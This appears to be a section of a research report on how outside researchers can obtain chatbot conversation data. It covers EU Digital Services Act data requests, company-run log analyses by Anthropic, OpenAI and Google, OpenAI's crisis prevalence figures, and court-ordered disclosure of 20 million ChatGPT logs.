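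Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that studies elections, sued X in Berlin to try to get access to public data faster. It brought the case with the legal group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, and Albert and Leerssen's *Workshop Report* gives it as an example of how researchers might use the courts. In February 2025, shortly before Germany's federal election, the court issued an interim order in the non-profit's favour. X contested the order, and the proceedings continued until after the election.

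The case concerned a company's duty to share public posts. It would be a poor model for a dispute over access to conversations, because a vetted researcher needs the coordinator to request that data. If the Irish coordinator refuses, the researcher's dispute is with a public authority under Irish administrative law. If it approves, OpenAI could also go to court, and Matheson's note already discusses how companies can challenge a request in Ireland.

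In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch, the Mozilla Foundation and the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory organised a "mass request" (AlgorithmWatch, *Reality check and a special present*, 2025). Several groups asked platforms including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube for a daily list of the most viral posts in each EU country. A joint request makes it harder for a company to treat applicants differently, and the groups can compare the answers.

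### What makes applications hard

The most common complaint is that researchers have to specify data they have never seen. At a workshop in March 2025, nearly every researcher with a planned project had this problem, according to Albert and Leerssen. Companies' data catalogues were supposed to help, but Weller described them as underdeveloped and highly superficial. GESIS planned a public monitor to track the catalogues.

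Workshop participants suggested starting with an exploratory request and refining later ones, or asking former employees what a company is likely to store. Both ideas are sensible, but an exploratory request is hard to reconcile with the Irish regulator's demand that applicants justify all the data they request. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2024) had already concluded in its report on a 2024 pilot that researchers need a way to update their applications and that companies should provide inventories of their data.

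Researchers also worry that systemic risk has no fixed definition. This lets them study a wide range of problems but also allows political pressure over which ones count. Some at the workshop thought matching a project to a regulator's priorities would help it succeed, and asked how this would affect their independence. So far the vagueness looks like a smaller obstacle than the paperwork, since the TikTok application appears to have passed on systemic risk but failed on security and its choice of data.

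#### Security, lawyers and money

Weller's list of requirements includes a data management plan, a data protection impact assessment and compliance with ISO 27001 and 27002, two international standards for information security. A large university may already have most of this in place, but a small non-profit would have to build it or pay someone else to provide it. Many researchers at the workshop had no template for the impact assessment and asked for shared ones. If two universities apply together, they also need a contract that settles which security rules they must follow and who is liable for a leak.

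Participants at the workshop liked the idea of a secure environment run by a trusted third party such as GESIS. Some had used platforms' own environments to analyse public data and found them so restrictive that the work was hardly worth the effort. Under the European Commission's delegated regulation, the coordinator doesn't have to accept a company's preference for its own environment.

Funding makes getting access harder for non-profits, which often depend on project grants. A funder may not want to pay for a study before the team has the data, but the team has to show that it can protect the data before it gets them. Applying could also take up about 41 weeks, or 40% of a two-year grant, if the coordinator took the full 80 working days to refuse, the team needed two months to reapply, and the second review took as long as the first. Funders could help by paying for the preparation separately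 and releasing the rest of the grant if the coordinator approves.

### The companies' objections and the regulators' position

When the EU was drafting the detailed rules, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. They wanted researchers to be accountable for any misuse. Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell data. But the companies can cite the precedent of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through an app an academic had built. The vetting procedure exists partly to prevent a repeat, so the precedent supports strict conditions more than refusing access.

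Companies can also narrow a request through how they interpret "data", which the Digital Services Act does not define. According to *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), platforms tend to take the word to mean aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. That reading would cover AlgorithmWatch's request for counts but exclude internal guidelines and nearly every conversation. The delegated regulation's own examples suggest a broader meaning, since they include individual users' histories.

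The companies are more cooperative in public. At the May 2026 roundtable, they said they were willing to help the first requests go smoothly. TikTok has published examples of datasets that vetted researchers may request, though it accepts requests only through Coimisiún na Meán.

When the rules took effect, the European Board for Digital Services, in which the national coordinators work together, said that the process had to enable research while protecting users' privacy and companies' legitimate interests. The coordinators have since been preparing joint guidance. Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* notes that their workload is very uneven, because the Irish regulator oversees Meta, X, TikTok and Google. The Irish regulator therefore encourages researchers elsewhere in the EU to start with their own coordinator. Goanta and Iamnitchi say that a half-prepared application wastes a place in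 a long queue.

### What would be different for conversations

OpenAI is also established in Ireland, so requests for ChatGPT data will join the same queue, and the lessons about language, lawyers and security largely apply. Researchers should find it slightly easier to work out what data exists. They have seen thousands of exported ChatGPT histories and know what a conversation log looks like, whereas nobody outside Google knows exactly how it records clicks. They know much less about OpenAI's safety filters and internal tests, and will depend on its catalogue for those.

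Most of the dispute over public data has little relevance to ChatGPT, because its conversations are private. X's critics could demand the right to scrape posts because they were already on the open web. Participants at the workshop argued that failed requests may strengthen a researcher's legal case for scraping, but a researcher who can't get private conversations from OpenAI can't scrape them instead.

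Privacy will be a much stronger objection to sharing chatbot conversations than it was to sharing posts. Weller's reply about paying customers is strong against X, which charges high fees for access to posts, but weak against a company that doesn't sell access to its users' conversations. Chatbot users also have more to lose, so a coordinator that found the TikTok team's security plan inadequate would presumably demand more from a team that wanted to read what teenagers wrote about self-harm.

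The publication requirement could become the hardest to meet. Goanta and Iamnitchi's application failed partly because it didn't explain well enough what the team would publish and how it would protect personal data. They doubt that ordinary peer review suits the most sensitive data, because nobody outside the team is allowed to see it. Reviewers of a study of chatbot conversations would have to trust the team's judgement about whether a reply was dangerous. The Vienna department could partly solve this by asking the coordinator, in its application, to let two outside reviewers grade a random sample of replies in the secure environment without seeing the team's grades.

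A first application for ChatGPT data might do best to ask only for counts, as AlgorithmWatch did. For example, a team could request the monthly number of conversations in which OpenAI's filter detected a risk of suicide, broken down by age group and by what the safeguards did next. The counts would involve little or no personal data and would give the team the base rates it needs to justify the size of a later sample. But they would depend on OpenAI's own filter, and the team couldn't check any of ChatGPT's replies until a second application succeeded.

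## Access through AI companies or the courts

Researchers who don't want to wait for a regulator can ask a company to cooperate. A chatbot's provider can search all the conversations it stores, including those of people who would never donate them. The largest providers now publish studies based on their logs, and Anthropic has let a few outside teams choose the research questions.

### How Anthropic analyses its logs

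Anthropic's main tool for studying real chatbot conversations is Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced it in *Clio* (2024).

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. Marta's conversation might become "asks how to support a relative who has stopped taking medication".
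2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm called k-means then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. The tool drops every group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Another model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
5. A final check removes any group whose description still contains private information. The tool then sorts the rest under broader headings.

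Analysts see only the descriptions and the size of each group, so they couldn't read what Marta wrote about Paul. They also couldn't tell whether Claude gave her good advice, unless they had included that as a question.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on about 19,500 invented conversations, and it put 94% of them in the right broad category. For invented conversations about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%. In a separate test on 5,000 real conversations, about 10% contained private information, but none of the tool's final descriptions did. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

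When Anthropic looks for misuse, it skips the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. It used this method to find a network of automated accounts that were all requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a researcher with one donated history would have seen nothing wrong.

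The company can also check its own safety filters. Tamkin and colleagues compared the filters' decisions with a model's rating of how worrying each group of conversations was. The filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV. But the tool looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can easily miss a single extreme case, and it can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

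Anthropic still uses the tool for work of this kind. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.01% of US conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules. If this was a simple random sample, the model found at most five conversations that broke the rules, too few to reveal a trend.

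### Studies of ordinary use

OpenAI published its best-known usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, with economists from Harvard and Duke in September 2025. It covered over 1.1 million conversations, according to *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Practical guidance was the largest category, at 28.8% of messages, and only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day, so 1.9% would still be about 49 million a day. The OpenAI study excluded minors.

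Its successor is OpenAI Signals, a set of 24 spreadsheets that anyone can download and reuse. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) describes the third version, from October 2026. For each month from July 2024 to September 2026, a model sorted a million messages into 23 topics. An earlier version used 100,000 messages a month, according to OpenAI's *Data Dictionary*, so sampling margins of error should now be about a third as large.

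OpenAI has published the instructions it gave the model for labeling messages. An outsider can run them on donated chat histories and check whether the labels make sense, but can't repeat the count on the messages OpenAI holds. The sample also leaves out business accounts, deleted accounts and people who don't let OpenAI train on their data. People who confide in ChatGPT about an illness may be more likely than average to opt out of training, in which case the spreadsheets undercount such conversations.

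Google has published a larger study. Its first ATLAS report, from July 2026, used 15 million anonymised conversations, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *What Google's new AI study tells us*. For an analysis of image requests, described in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google used a method called Urania, which relies on differential privacy. In its strictest form, differential privacy means that for any possible result

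P(result with Marta's conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The analyst chooses ε. If it is 0.1, including Marta's conversation can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, so a reader learns almost nothing about her. Anthropic's tool has no such mathematical guarantee. The price is random noise, which matters little for common uses of a chatbot but can hide a rare harm.

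### Studies of emotional use and wellbeing

Companies can also combine logs with surveys. In early 2025, Phang and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional content and surveyed over 4,000 users. They also ran a 28-day experiment with nearly 1,000 people. Very heavy users showed more signs of dependence, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Another university could repeat the experiment, but only OpenAI has the logs needed to repeat the search.

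Anthropic published a similar study on 2 December 2026. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to their usage data, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) reports that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

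The result suits a company that wants people to use its product, though that doesn't make it wrong. But more than 70% of the original group didn't take part in the second survey, and people whose lives had got worse may have been less likely to reply. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since people who are doing well may find it easier to use a chatbot deliberately.

Without using any company's logs, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time with people, although most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks. The experiment is better evidence about cause and effect than a survey matched to logs. With logs, though, the researchers might have learned which kinds of conversation had replaced human company.

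### Estimates of how many users are in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published figures that safety researchers had wanted. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts these shares to 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare". Critics quoted in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) replied that even a tiny share of 800 million weekly users is a huge number.

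No donation study is large enough to produce such estimates, but OpenAI's figures are very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose 0.10% of users wrote about suicidal plans, and OpenAI's method found all of them but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others. The measured share would be 0.15%, and a third of the flagged users would be false alarms. The method could also miss people who hint at their plans. To check the figures, outsiders would need the exact definitions, the error rates and a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations for clinicians to read in a secure environment.

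The weekly figures also don't show whether the same people appear every week. If different people do, the total over a year would be much higher. And because the figures describe what users wrote, they don't show whether ChatGPT helped those users or made things worse.

### Letting outsiders choose the questions

In spring 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) announced the results on 26 August. The company believes this was the first time outsiders had run public independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

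Each group wrote questions and tested them on WildChat, the public dataset. Anthropic then ran the final questions on Claude conversations from April and May, using Anthropic Insights. The researchers received descriptions and totals but never saw the Claude conversations themselves.

| Group | Data | Subject | Share of conversations in groups that Anthropic redacted or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
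| A Stanford lab on language and social technologies | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people divide work with Claude | 4.3% |
| An Oxford lab on human information processing | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How users' feelings relate to Claude's behaviour | 3.9%, not counting one question whose results Anthropic removed entirely |
| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | About 250,000 conversations with Claude Code, a programming tool | How much time the tool saves | 3.0% |

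The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. According to the Oxford group's early results, users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. None of the three projects was about users in crisis.

The contracts let Anthropic review the researchers' work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It couldn't block a finding for being embarrassing. But the company chose groups it already knew, paid for the runs and had the final say on which data to share.

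Anthropic's redactions matter most for research on misuse. The company told the groups what people had tried to do, but withheld descriptions of how they had got around its safeguards. This is sensible for public data, but researchers who study jailbreaks need those descriptions. Anthropic could let them see the descriptions under a confidentiality agreement.

#### How a study of self-harm would have to work

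The tool can easily make a chatbot look worse than it is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, the model will find one in every conversation. The model may also describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic strongly recommends against using the size of the resulting groups of conversations to estimate how common a harm is.

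Questions with fixed answers are safer than open-ended grouping. A team could ask whether the user mentions suicidal thoughts, with "yes", "no" and "unclear" as options, and then whether Claude gave details of a crisis service. Fixed answers would also help with conversations that change subject. Open-ended grouping puts each conversation in only one group, though about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If a student asks for help with an essay and later writes that she wants to die, the tool could file the conversation under homework.

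Nobody outside Anthropic can read the conversations to check how often the model answers wrongly. Testing the questions on WildChat helps, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. The team could write a few thousand artificial conversations with known answers and have Anthropic mix them into the run. The share that the model labels incorrectly would give a rough error rate without exposing any real user.

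#### Whether the totals protect users

Anthropic wants the released data to meet the EDPB's three draft criteria for anonymity, so that the GDPR would not apply to it. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, though they linked one group to a popular piece of open-source software. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that this type of system can still leak private information, and argues that the Imperial audit doesn't rule this out. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially, which should improve privacy but will also hide more of the rare cases that safety researchers are looking for.

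### Which forms of cooperation exist

| Form | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the questions | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company releases totals | OpenAI and Anthropic do this | The company | The company decides what to release; anyone can publish an analysis of it |
| Company staff and academics write a study together | OpenAI does this | Both, within what the company allows | The company has a say through its staff |
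| The company runs outsiders' questions | Anthropic has finished a pilot and is inviting interest in more studies | The outsiders, within the limits of the tool | The outsiders, after a limited review |
| The company runs outsiders' own classifier | No public scheme appears to exist | The outsiders | Would depend on the contract |
| Outsiders read conversations in a secure room | No public scheme appears to exist | The outsiders | Would depend on the contract |

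Grants and free use of a model can pay for research, but they don't in themselves give anyone access to logs.

The fourth option is worth trying. For example, a provider could run Moore and colleagues' coding tool for delusions on a random sample of its logs and return only the totals. A secure room would be better for judging whether replies were safe, but the provider and the researchers would both need a legal basis and an exception for sensitive data.

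### Scale in exchange for independence

For many questions, cooperating with an AI company is the quickest way to get recent evidence from a large number of users. The Anthropic pilot took about six months from the first agreements to publication, and the raw conversations never left the company. A small non-profit could take part in a study like this without building a secure server or hiring a lawyer for each country.

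But the company decides which subjects are available and can end the arrangement at any time. A team that hopes to do a second study has a reason to soften its criticism in the first. Payment from the company can add to the problem. In Johnston, Holtz and colleagues' *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's programming tool Codex, the two outside academics worked as "paid contractors for OpenAI". They disclosed this, and it doesn't show that they changed anything, but they weren't independent researchers for the purposes of this report.

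The companies' reports are also difficult to replicate. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes Anka Reuel of Stanford as saying that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel helps to lead the AI Observatory, which combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. The conversations are useful for comparing chatbots, but they come from only about 5,000 users, too few to confirm an estimate like OpenAI's 0.07%.

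Surveys may not settle disagreements either. *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* (Voss, 2026) reports that Bick and colleagues compared what workers said they used AI for with chat logs from OpenAI and Microsoft, and found correlations as low as 0.10. Workers may misremember, and the logs may miss some kinds of work. Without access to the logs, outsiders have little chance of learning which explanation matters more.

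A team that accepts a company's help should publish its questions and analysis plan before the analysis begins, get a contract that guarantees its right to publish, and report everything the company removed. It should pay its staff with money from sources other than the company. Compulsory access under the DSA may eventually provide a better check on OpenAI's crisis estimates, because OpenAI wouldn't choose the researchers.

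### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A court can make a company hand over logs. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for using their articles without permission. In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, a process called discovery. The publishers wanted conversation logs to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced their work.

OpenAI had drawn a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample without identifying details. In early December she refused to reconsider the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*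 (2025).

OpenAI (2025) had filed an objection with the district judge, Sidney Stein. It proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work. Stein rejected this proposal and the argument that disclosure would invade users' privacy, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Berg (2026), in *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*, dates the ruling to 5 January 2026.

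According to the National Law Review, Wang considered three safeguards sufficient: the sample is a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds, OpenAI has to remove identifying details, and a protective order limits how the parties may use the evidence. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that some of the terms are "attorneys' eyes only", which would normally keep even the Times's reporters from reading the conversations.

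This sample would be unusually useful to a safety researcher because it contains about 145 times as many conversations as the InVivoGPT collection, and OpenAI chose them at random instead of relying on volunteers. But the order gives researchers no right to see it. Discovery is meant for the parties to a case, and the judges approved disclosure because the logs could help decide a copyright dispute. A researcher hired by the publishers as an expert might get access, but would have to keep the conversations confidential and couldn't use them for a separate study of suicidal users.

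The ruling could help researchers indirectly, because OpenAI can hardly argue now that it has no practical way to draw a random sample of conversations and remove identifying details. It can still argue that removing names doesn't make conversations anonymous, and the evidence on re-identification supports that. A European regulator would also have to apply the GDPR, which gives users more protection than the judges had to consider.

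### Conversations quoted in lawsuits over self-harm

Families who sue a chatbot company can make conversations public by quoting them in court documents. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint quotes his conversations with ChatGPT and alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI responded that the complaint quoted selected parts of the conversations and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

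Such cases can reveal information that donated histories rarely contain. ChatGPT's export doesn't appear to include safety flags, so the complaint is unusual evidence that a filter may detect danger without the company intervening. Researchers can also turn the quoted passages into test cases for newer models. But lawyers choose passages that help their side, and a reply that looks appalling on its own may follow several that urged the user to get help. Outsiders can't judge the whole conversation until a court unseals the full record.

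The GDPR doesn't protect the data of people who have died, though some national laws do, but it still protects living relatives and friends who appear in the conversations. Article 9 allows the use of sensitive data for legal claims, but that exception doesn't cover a later study. A European team should therefore copy only the passages it needs and remove details about other people, even if newspapers have already printed them.
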